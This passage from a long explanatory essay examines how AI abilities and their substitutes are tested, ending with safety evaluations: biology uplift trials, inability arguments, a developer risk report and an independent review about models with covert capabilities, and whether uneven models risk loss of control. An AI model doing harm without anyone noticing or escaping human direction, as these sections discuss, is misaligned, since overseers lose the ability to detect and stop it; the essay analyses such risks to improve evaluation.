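A more direct remedy is to change the weights as the model works. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that does something like this, continually adjusting the weights to take in new experiences. Karten and colleagues tried a version of this with Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google. Gemma played Pokémon Red for 256 steps, and another model scored its moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro then supplied better moves for the low-scoring stretches, and the researchers trained Gemma on these moves. The game resumed where it had stopped, and the cycle repeated.

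Gemma kept reaching new milestones this way, while an untrained copy made no progress. Gemma did learn during the task, but this falls short of the memory in the AGI definition. It learned from a stronger model's corrections as well as its own experience. The chart of results covers "the five advancing runs", which suggests that other runs did not advance. Progress through the game also doesn't show that the model could later recall a particular event, or that it kept its older skills.

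### Does a reliable workaround count as an ability?

Many people would say that a model has an ability even if it looks up the information it needs. An engineer who looks up a formula in a handbook still gets credit for the bridge, and someone who wants a correct balance sheet has little reason to care whether the model remembered the format or read it in a file. A program that finds the shortest path through a maze works quite differently from a person with a sense of direction, but denying that it can find the way would be the kind of prejudice that *Deflating Deflationism* describes.

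One critic of the AGI definition adds that its rules are inconsistent because they let a model use writing to support its reasoning but not its memory. GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that lets it write out its reasoning before answering, yet the definition forbids the equivalent of a notebook. Cost can't justify the distinction, since training a model is also very expensive. The critic also questions the assumption that a mind has to be a single unit. In the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, wolf-like animals are no cleverer than wolves individually, but a pack of four or five thinks as one person. Testing each animal separately would miss the person that the pack forms.

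The critic is right that the line is partly arbitrary. The definition could have counted a model and its notebook as one system, and any model that can use a notebook would then have scored above zero for memory. But the ban on tools is not unfair, because most adults can give the gist of a short story two days after reading it, without notes, and the definition requires the same of the model.

The distinction also matters in practice. Two people using calculators would get the same marks on any test in which neither mistyped, even if only one of them could do arithmetic. But if both are working out 340 × 21 and accidentally type 3,400, the calculator will show 71,400. The person who can do arithmetic will notice that the answer should be around 7,000, while the other will write down 71,400.

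Substitutes for memory differ from memory in similar ways. Keeping everything in the context takes disproportionately more compute as a task gets longer. Notes may leave out details that seemed unimportant at the time but matter later. A single false note can mislead a model for 1,800 turns. People also misremember things and trust bad notes, but someone who had just walked across a room would stop believing a note that said walking was impossible.

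### Claims about a model and claims about a system

Part of this disagreement disappears once people say whether their claims are about the model or the whole system. Morris and colleagues distinguish the model layer from the system layer, which includes the tools and the interface. Their jaggedness index compares a model without tools to people without aids. They point out that in practice both the model and the people would have calculators, code and search engines, which could change the results substantially.

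In a fair comparison, therefore, either both sides have tools or neither does. Comparing a model that has a search engine with a person answering from memory overstates the model's ability, while comparing a model that has lost its notes with an office worker who has a filing cabinet understates it.

Whether to test the whole system or the model alone depends on the decision the results will inform. A company choosing software for its accounts department should test the whole system, because that is what it will use. Someone who wants to predict how the same model will perform with different tools, or without its current ones, needs to know what the model can do by itself.

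Anthropic's statement that "Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed with vision alone" describes the information the model received from the game, though it sounds like a claim about the model itself. That description may be entirely accurate, but qingze reasons that the system must also have had some form of notes or summaries, because no context window could hold a whole game. A fuller claim would be that Fable 5 finished a game it knew well from its training data, using screenshots and probably some kind of written memory.

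### A test that both sides could accept

Both sides could agree to test whether the substitute works under all the conditions the claim covers. The person making the claim would first state which system it covers, for what range of tasks, and at what cost and error rate. A tester would then vary those conditions, concentrating on the ones where the substitute is most likely to fail. The system has the ability, by whatever means, in the range where the substitute works, and the claim must cover only that range.

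One case that passes is route-finding in the Pokémon games, where the claim is that Gemini 3.1 Pro can find short routes past obstacles if it has a text map and can write programs. Karten and colleagues compared its routes between fixed points on the map with the shortest possible ones. At first its routes were nearly 50% worse, but the model repaired its programs as it played, and the gap soon fell below 10% and stayed there for the rest of a 24-hour run. These figures cover only the best tenth of the navigation programs. Still, a correct route-finding program works as well on an unfamiliar map as on a famous one, so the substitute should work wherever the claim applies. The results don't show that Gemini can find its way by sight, because its programs need the text map.

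The claim that Fable 5 can play Pokémon games from screenshots and its own notes has weaker support. It covers games the model remembers poorly as well as those it knows by heart, so a tester should try more than one game. Fable 5 won a badge in FireRed in qingze's run and finished the game in Anthropic's, but it could not get past the first road in Crystal. One failed run is not enough to explain the failure, and a newer model might succeed, but for now the evidence supports only the narrower claim about FireRed.

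## Tests that separate an ability from its substitute

Fable 5 remembers one of the two Pokémon games it played better than the other, but the games also differ in other ways. A cleaner test changes only one thing, chosen so that the ability and the suspected substitute would produce different results. Pfungst did this with Hans by varying only whether the questioner could see the card.

### Removing the image or the question

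An input-removal test takes away the input that the ability needs. In a vision test, for example, the tester deletes the image, keeps the question and marks the answers as usual. If a model still beats chance, some of the questions can be answered without the image, and getting them right isn't evidence that the model can see. As with the mirage results, this doesn't show that the model ignores images when it has them.

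The tester can also delete the question and keep the image. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, using PoVisLE, a set of questions about pictures related to Polish language and culture. While writing the questions, they had already replaced or reworded any that models could answer from the text alone.

| Model and type of question | Complete | No question | No image |
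|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, multiple choice | 63% | 48% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4, yes/no | 79% | 51% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4, open | 57% | 0% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, multiple choice | 61% | 53% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, yes/no | 81% | 45% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, open | 55% | 0% | 1% |

Without the image, both models fell to about chance on yes/no questions and almost to zero on open ones, so most of these questions require the image.

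The multiple-choice figures are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 scored 24% without the image, but this may reflect consistent guessing rather than knowledge. A model got credit only if it chose the right answer in every rotation of the options. Kołos and colleagues put random guessing at 0.4% under this rule, but they assumed a fresh guess for each rotation. The questions have 4.3 options on average, so a model that knew nothing but picked the same answer in every rotation would be right about a quarter of the time.

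Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same with the image, but Sonnet 5's score fell far more when the image was removed. The size of the drop depends on how a model guesses as well as on how much it sees, so this doesn't show that Sonnet 5 sees better or relies more on images. Without the image, it may have declined to answer, or picked a different option whenever the order of the options changed.

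Removing the question had a surprisingly small effect on multiple-choice scores. Six model configurations still got 40–56% right from the picture and the options. If a photograph shows a plate of pierogi and only one option is a dish, a model can choose it without reading the question. A good multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a model understands questions in Polish, though it doesn't show that the model fails to understand them. A further run with only the options, like the one Uebayashi and colleagues included, would show how often models can answer correctly without the picture or the question.

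A benchmark can pass both checks and still contain a shortcut. If the image has a hospital's letter in the corner, removing the image also removes the letter, so the score falls whether the model was relying on the letter or on the lungs.

### Making the usual answer wrong

The pictures of animals with an extra leg were a counterfactual test, in which the usual answer is wrong. Suppose a model reads the number of legs from the picture 60% of the time and otherwise gives the usual number for that animal. It scores 100% on ordinary animals, because both methods give the right answer, and 60% on animals with an extra leg, so only the altered pictures measure how often it reads the image.

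If a model keeps giving the usual number, its answers follow its expectation rather than the evidence in those pictures. It may still have detected the extra leg, as the image encoders that Vo and colleagues examined usually did. A model that correctly counts a fifth leg may still miss a fainter change.

Xie and Alanwar used altered colours to measure how much naming an object strengthens a model's expectation of its colour. In photographs, they recoloured objects that have a usual colour, such as bananas, carrots and stop signs, and drew a box around each one. They then asked six open vision-language models either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" They also reduced the colour in the photographs in steps, so that the pictures gave less and less evidence of the object's colour.

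With the colours at full strength, the models reported the colour in the picture 64–79% of the time. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. For things without a usual colour, such as cars and umbrellas, naming the object made no difference or helped slightly, so the drop for bananas probably comes from what the models expect of bananas. As the colours faded, naming the object lowered the probability of the right answer more in five of the six models. The reduction was 6–12% of that probability at first and 10–36% by the fourth step.

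These figures probably understate the effect of expectation, because the comparison measures only the effect of the word. A model can still recognise a banana that the question calls an "object", just as models recognised the parrots in the leg-counting test, so the models' expectations may also account for some of the other wrong answers.

### Letting two cues disagree

In a cue-conflict test, the model gets two cues to the same quantity that disagree slightly. The tester works out from the answers how much weight the model gave each cue. Changing a robot's instruction while keeping the scene the same is a similar test, except that the instruction and the scene point to different tasks.

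A low weight on the image is not necessarily a fault, because a sensible person would also trust a written measurement over a blurred photograph. The tester therefore needs a standard, called an ideal observer, which is a calculation of the best answer anyone could give with cues of that accuracy. If the errors in the two cues are independent and follow a bell curve, the best answer is a weighted average. The weight on the image is

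w = σₜ² / (σᵥ² + σₜ²)

where σᵥ is the typical error when the model has only the image and σₜ is the typical error when it has only the text. Suppose the typical error is 0.03 with the image and 0.06 with the text. The image then deserves a weight of 0.8. If it puts a marker at 0.50 and the text puts it at 0.60, the best answer is 0.52. If blurring the image raises its error to 0.12, its weight falls to 0.2 and the best answer becomes 0.58.

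Xie and Alanwar ran this experiment on the same six models. Each picture showed a red marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1, at one of six levels of blur. A sentence gave the marker's position, either exactly or as a range, with the widest range covering half the line. They first measured each model's errors with the picture alone and with the sentence alone. They then showed each model both together, 250 times for each of the 36 combinations of blur and vagueness. The positions given by the picture and the sentence differed by up to 0.10.

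For each model, they plotted the weight the model gave the image against the weight the ideal observer would give it. A slope of 1 means the model adjusts its weights as much as it should, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't adjust them at all.

| Model | Slope against the simple formula | Slope against the stricter ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
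| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The stricter ideal is based on a literal reading of the sentence, in which "between 0.4 and 0.6" rules out every position outside that range and favours none inside it. A bell curve does not capture this. All six models fall short of the stricter ideal. When the ideal weight on the image rises from 0.2 to 0.8, Phi-4-multimodal's weight rises by only about 0.07 and Qwen3-VL-32B's by about 0.49. Two of the models look almost perfect by the simple formula, so the results depend a good deal on which ideal is used.

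The slopes also make the models look more like the ideal observer than they are. Between 39% and 78% of the answers exactly matched the midpoint of the stated range. A weight of 0.3 on the image may therefore mean that a model copied the text in 70% of trials and read the image in the other 30%, whereas an ideal observer would blend the two in every trial. The models give the image more weight when it is more reliable, but often by switching between the image and the text.

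Xie and Alanwar also made positions hard to judge by removing the ruler. Five models then almost stopped using the image, giving it a weight of 0.00 to 0.07 where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20. With a sharp image and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B relied too much on the image, giving it a weight of 0.70. When Xie and Alanwar dropped the instruction to combine the two sources, the slope rose in four of the five models they retested, so the slopes partly reflect the prompt.

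There is no such comparison for the recoloured objects. Xie and Alanwar tried to calculate how much expectation should influence the answer, but their prediction was off by up to 0.32 even for things with no usual colour, where expectation should have had no effect.

### Training a guesser on the test

Asking a model to guess without the image shows which questions it can already answer that way, but misses patterns in the questions that the model hasn't yet learned. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for those patterns directly.

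In one test, researchers split a benchmark into five parts. They trained a small text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and correct answers from four parts and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been left out. The model is never scored on a question it trained on, so any improvement must come from something the questions have in common.

| Benchmark | Guesser's gain from training (points) | GPT-4o without images |
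|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of indoor spaces) | +17.9 | 34.0% (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench (depth, counting and position) | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | +5.4 | Not tested |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU (college subjects) | −0.7 | 52.3% |

The two methods give quite different results. GPT-4o got more than half of the MMMU questions right without images, but training the guesser on the other MMMU questions didn't improve its score. GPT-4o probably relied on general knowledge. The untrained guesser scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench and 24.2% on MMStar, so the two benchmarks would have seemed about equally sound if it had been tested only without training. Training raised its score by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 points on MMStar.

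Software generated many of the VSI-Bench and CV-Bench questions from templates, and the answers follow obvious patterns. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the answer in 60 of the 64 that mention them, and a bookcase is the answer in none of the 42 that mention one.

A model that takes the test normally never sees the answers to the other questions, but it can still learn the patterns if its training data came from the same templates. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 new questions generated the same way as VSI-Bench's. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Most of the apparent improvement in spatial perception could therefore have come from learning the usual answers.

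Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters that targeted predictable questions. The trained model's score without the videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with them fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap therefore widened from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. This check was useful because a filter can easily distort scores, as B-Clean did.

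A large gain shows that someone could exploit the questions, but not that the models on the leaderboard have done so. A small gain doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a stronger guesser might find more. On MMMU, the change Brown and colleagues measured rose from −0.7 to +5.4 points when they counted right answers instead of averaging the probability given to them. A guesser that reads only text will also miss any shortcut in the pictures.

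### Looking inside the model

In all these tests, researchers infer what a model does from its answers. They can also examine the numbers it computes along the way. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact from those numbers, such as how many legs an animal has. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter or switch off part of the model and see whether the answer changes.

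Xie and Alanwar review several studies of this kind. In one, the model encoded the image correctly but lost the information when weighing it against prior expectations. Another traced this override of image information to a few late-layer attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Audio models lose information in two places. Encoders trained to recognise speech discard pitch and volume in their deeper layers. A probe can read some of the information that gets through, but the model's answer follows the spoken words. Developers would have to fix the encoder for the first problem and the language model for the second, and they could not tell from a test score which problem they had.

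These findings don't yet form a single account. One study found that expectation dominates in the early layers and the image dominates in later ones, while another found that later layers suppress the image. The studies used different tasks, so both may be right.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists also have to work out from test results whether two abilities are separate. People with aphasia who can still do sums are evidence that arithmetic doesn't depend on language. But the arithmetic test may have been easier, so that a mild general impairment caused failure only on the harder language test. A patient with the opposite pattern, who talks fluently but can't do sums, rules this out, and the two patterns together are called a double dissociation.

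If both scores rose with one general ability, whoever did better on one test could not do worse on the other, so a crossover means that at least two things affect the scores.

Those two things need not be the two abilities under study. In the PoVisLE experiment, Sonnet 5 beat GPT-5.4 on multiple choice, 53% to 48%, when the models had the picture but no question. GPT-5.4 won, 24% to 4%, when they had the question but no picture. Different guessing habits could explain this apparent double dissociation between using pictures and using text just as well as different abilities could.

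A more convincing version would test a single model. Researchers would need to find components that, when switched off, ruin answers that depend on the image but barely affect answers to text questions, and other components that have the opposite effect. Switching off an equal number of random components should have neither effect. The model's scores on both kinds of question should start well away from 0% and 100%, where a change can't show up.

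Researchers could use such components to examine a suspect benchmark. If a model's scores on a supposed vision test barely changed without the image components but fell sharply without the language ones, the model was using language to get them.

According to Xie and Alanwar, researchers found units in 18 language models that respond selectively to language, and switching them off hurt language scores far more than switching off random units. This is only part of a double dissociation, which would also require units whose loss damages reasoning but not language. In other work they cite, researchers found only a partial separation between the mechanisms for grammar and those for using language. Failing to find a double dissociation would not prove that there is only one ability, because a network may spread two abilities over the same components.

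### Humanity's First Exam

A model may also have an ability that works only some of the time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a benchmark of easy questions. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. In one prompt, the model has to say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

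According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 79 of the families include images and 57 are text only. Google keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the prompt was simple, that it needed no expertise and that failing it would look absurd. At least three of four human raters answered each original prompt correctly, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

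The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models, without web search or code, and calculated three main scores.

| Measure | What earns credit | Best five models |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A right answer on a single try | 96–98% |
| Family pass@4 | Solving a family at least once in repeated tries | 100% |
| Family pass⁴ | Four tries at each of the four prompts, with all 16 answers right | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

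The difference between the last two scores is the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 points for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 80.1 points. Claude Fable 5.2 got all 16 answers right in 73.7% of families, and the weakest model did so in 18.6%.

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so prompts with images produced wrong answers at least about twice as often as text-only prompts.

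The distribution of errors helps show whether this is a missing faculty or an unreliable one. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were scattered at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families.

Astra answered each of 544 prompts six times, giving 3,264 answers, of which about 72 were wrong. The usual estimate of four successes in a row is the share of possible sets of four tries that contain no error. One error in six tries rules out 10 of the 15 possible sets, so a family with any error loses at least two thirds of its credit. Astra lost credit equal to about 10.3 families. From this we estimate that its errors fell in just 11 to 15 families, where it was wrong on 20–27% of tries, and that it made no errors in the other 121 or more.

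Two weaknesses could produce that result. Astra might occasionally fail on any version of a question, which would be unreliability. Or it might always solve three versions and always fail the fourth, as one would expect of a substitute that stops working when the layout changes. The perfect score on family pass@4 rules out the second possibility only if a model has to solve each of the four prompts at least once. Results for individual prompts would distinguish between these possibilities.

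Solving a problem once is also weak evidence when the answer is a small number. Someone who could see only that there were three, four or five mugs, and guessed each time, would have an 80% chance of being right at least once in four tries.

The effect of extra reasoning is more informative. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. A model that makes a mistake on a text problem can often correct it by working through the problem again, so the ability seems present but unreliable. If the model has misread an image, more reasoning starts from the same wrong information. The errors with images therefore point to weak perception. This counts as a missing faculty in the broad sense, which includes weak abilities, but the best models are clearly not blind.

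These results don't show that the best models are less reliable than people. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the five best models. A person with that accuracy and randomly scattered errors would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People's errors are probably concentrated too, so a fair comparison would require testing people under the same rule. Because of how the prompts were selected, the scores also overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general.

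### Valid and false conclusions

| Method | Valid conclusion | Typical false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Some questions don't need the image | The model ignores images it receives |
| Remove the question | The image and options often give away the answer | The model can't understand the question |
| Make the usual answer wrong | Expectation can override this evidence | The model can't detect the change |
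| Make two cues disagree | How far each cue sways the answer, compared with its reliability | A low weight on the image means poor sight |
| Train a guesser on the test | The questions contain patterns that someone could exploit | The models on the leaderboard exploited them |
| Read internal information with a probe | The information is present in the model | The model uses the information |
| Find a double dissociation | More than one thing affects the scores | Without one, there is only one ability |
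| Repeat questions and vary them | How consistent the model is on these tasks | Any inconsistency means that the ability is missing |

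## Errors in safety evaluations

Developers and outside institutes test models for hazardous abilities, and they use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. A wrong conclusion from these tests can therefore do more harm than a wrong conclusion about why a model miscounted coffee mugs.

When a model's strong abilities compensate for missing ones, decisions based on safety evaluations can be wrong in two opposite ways. A false alarm occurs when a model's knowledge or fluent writing earns it a high score on a hazard test, although it lacks an ability needed to cause the harm in practice. False reassurance occurs when a test correctly shows that a model lacks an ability, but the model reaches the same result another way.

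After a false alarm, a developer may block harmless questions from students and doctors. After false reassurance, it may release a dangerous model without safeguards, which is usually much worse. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, and suppose false reassurance costs L times as much as a false alarm. If the safeguards work, they are worth having when pL is greater than 1 − p, which means

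p > 1/(1 + L)

If wrongly judging a model safe does 50 times as much harm as wrongly judging it dangerous, safeguards are worth having once the probability of danger exceeds about 2%. Evidence that a model is probably harmless may therefore not be enough to justify removing them.

### Virology questions and a laboratory trial

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known hazard test. Experts wrote its questions in technical language, and the model answers them on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. The study tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory.

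The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone received goals but no instructions for five tasks that stood in for the steps of a hazardous procedure. The judges did not know which group had produced the results.

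The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block hazardous questions. The models available at first included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and GPT-4.5. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, so neither had much influence on the results.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio and uncertainty |
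|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| Estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, completing all three core tasks. But so few people completed them that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given five successes in the internet group, we estimate that the AI group would have needed about 13 to show a statistically significant advantage. At the internet group's success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

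Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner than the comparison group, and a larger share of the AI group reached each step for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers chose an analysis that estimates the effect on a typical task. It gives an 85.5% probability that the models help at least a little. This figure is not the probability of danger, but it doesn't justify dismissing the hazard tests as false alarms either.

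The models helped far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63–6.87). Experts with only the internet had attempted four of the sets, and the beginners with AI beat them on three.

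The bottom of that interval, 2.63, is just above the top of the interval for a typical laboratory task, 2.62. The two ratios measure different things, so this gap does not establish a clean separation between knowing and doing. Since 55% of the internet group grew cells without AI, no model could have multiplied success on that task by more than about 1.8.

### Where the beginners went wrong

A natural explanation is that the models could provide the right information but could not teach the hands-on skill. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation because a video can show how to hold an instrument. The original counts for one task also seemed to support it. Of the 60 people with AI access who requested materials for the task, 56 appeared to have chosen the right ones, but only 12 completed it.

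Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, gave a different explanation. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the RAND research institute read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their recount, 27 of the 60 participants used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

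People could choose the materials entirely on the computer, so a lack of manual skill can't explain those 31 failures. The models had often given wrong advice about this choice. If everyone who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Hands-on skill still mattered, since 17 people failed despite having a workable plan.

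The way people used the models may also have limited the benefit. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. In the computer-based study, the models often did better alone than the beginners who used them. However, people in the laboratory trial who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully.

### Why neither study settles the other

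A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test shows that a model can answer hard questions written by experts. A beginner has to know what to ask, recognise bad advice and carry out the good advice by hand, and the test measures none of these skills.

The trial's results depend on the participants' questions, judgement and manual skill as well as the models' knowledge, so they can't show that the models lacked the knowledge the test measures. They also can't show what an experienced biologist could do with the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

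The trial also cannot show whether test scores predict practical help. The researchers chose models partly for their strong results on the Virology Capabilities Test, and participants could switch between them freely. A trial that tested this would have to randomly assign beginners to either a high-scoring or a low-scoring model.

A new trial might find a larger benefit than the 2025 trial did, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. There are signs that this has happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes an October 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". But without the design, sample or effect size, the remark is hard to compare with the 2025 trial.

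### Inability arguments

Besides pointing to safeguards, developers may make an inability argument, which claims that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks an ability that the harm would require. Testers usually measure only whether the model lacks the ability, not whether the harm requires it.

Suppose a library wants to know whether an AI agent could change the opening hours on its website. In the test, the agent sees screenshots and moves a mouse pointer. It misreads the website's small calendar and succeeds in only 3 of 20 attempts, so the tester concludes that it can't reliably change the hours. But the website also accepts typed commands, and the agent succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts when it uses them.

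The tester correctly believed that the agent reads screens badly, but wrongly assumed that changing the hours required reading a screen. More screenshot tests would have measured the weakness more precisely without revealing that mistake.

Several weak methods can also add up to a strong one. If an agent can try different methods and tell when one has failed, its chance of succeeding at least once is

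1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each p is the chance that one method works. Five methods that each work 15% of the time give a 56% chance of success. This assumes that the methods fail independently, and in practice one weakness may affect them all. The formula also doesn't apply if the first failure alerts someone who stops the agent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an inability argument. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report's case that misalignment poses little risk in high-stakes settings starts from the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The other claims concern how likely misalignment is and whether the company's safeguards would limit the damage. Anthropic lists first among the limitations that its models might have stronger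 covert capabilities than it believes, and second that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

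This makes the conclusion depend heavily on measurements of what the models can't do. The risk can be written as a product:

risk = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(nobody stops it, if it tries)

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is able to cause the harm, but has little evidence about the other two factors. Those factors may well be small, but the evaluator can't rely on that, so the highest defensible estimate of the risk is 1%. If the testers overlooked a tool, and with it the chance that the model is able to cause the harm is 10%, that estimate also rises to 10%, although the model is the same.

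The same mistake would matter much less if an evaluator had strong evidence that the model would not try, or that someone would stop it. Jurkovic and colleagues did not think Anthropic had provided enough such evidence. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they made no new measurements of the models. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but METR says that the company removed nothing and that none of the conclusions changed.

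### When models outgrow the tests

An argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability may not hold for the next model. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that the abilities useful for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Saturation, which means that models pass nearly all the tasks in a test, can make it hard to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. Such an argument needs tasks that the model fails. Suppose a test's hardest task takes an expert a day, and an early model can manage only tasks that take an expert an hour. Its failures are some evidence that it couldn't do a month-long project. Once a later model passes everything, the test can't show whether that model's limit is two days or two months.

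*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the day after Anthropic's report, noted this problem in its section on automated research. Anthropic still rated that risk as low, but its best task-based tests had saturated, and the commentator thought the company gave the rating with noticeably less conviction than before.

A saturated test can leave evaluators with weak evidence both for and against a model being dangerous. The test no longer shows a limit to the model's abilities, and the model's passes may not come from the ability that worries evaluators. A model may pass a coding test partly by remembering the solutions, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

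### Are uneven models safer?

If a dangerous plan requires many abilities, a model with a serious gap might be safer than one that is moderately good at everything. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this argument about loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people can no longer direct or stop. They suggest that a model with very uneven abilities may be a specialist that depends on people to fill its gaps. In their view, this dependence and the oversight likely to come with it arguably make the model less risky than one with more even abilities. They describe this as their own opinion, not company policy, and call for research to test it.

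The argument works as long as nothing makes up for the missing ability. Suppose a plan has four parts, each requiring a different ability, and fails if any part fails. An uneven model has a 95% chance of completing each of the first three parts but only a 5% chance of completing the fourth. An even model has the same average, with a 72.5% chance of completing each part. A tool that completes the fourth part 90% of the time would largely make up for the uneven model's weakness.

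| Model | Chance of success without the tool | Chance of success with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven (95%, 95%, 95%, 5%) | 4% | 77% |
| Even (72.5% for every part) | 28% | 34% |

Without the tool, the uneven model is much less likely than the even model to carry out the plan, as Morris and colleagues suggest, but with the tool it is more than twice as likely to succeed. An evaluator can't detect this from a single score for jaggedness, because the score doesn't show which ability is missing or how easily something else could supply it. A text interface may easily replace perception, while good judgement over several weeks may be much harder to supply from outside.

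People can also fill a gap in a model's abilities without necessarily overseeing the model. An experienced engineer who has to approve each step can spot a bad plan and refuse to continue. A beginner who carries out instructions by hand may not understand them well enough to object. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a model's wrong answers, and beginners may be no better at recognising dangerous ones.

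Morris and colleagues acknowledge much of this, noting that the profile of the whole deployed system may matter more than the model's alone. They also expect jaggedness to create risks of its own. A system with superhuman coding skill but little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. A model that excels at programming could also speed up AI research, even if people still had to supply the ideas.

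The DeepMind claim is therefore reasonable for a model working alone, but it offers little reassurance about a system with tools and helpers. An evaluator would need to show that nobody could easily supply the missing ability. Even then, the claim covers only loss of control and not misuse, because a person who wants to misuse a model may willingly do the parts it can't.

### Substitutes that work only in the test

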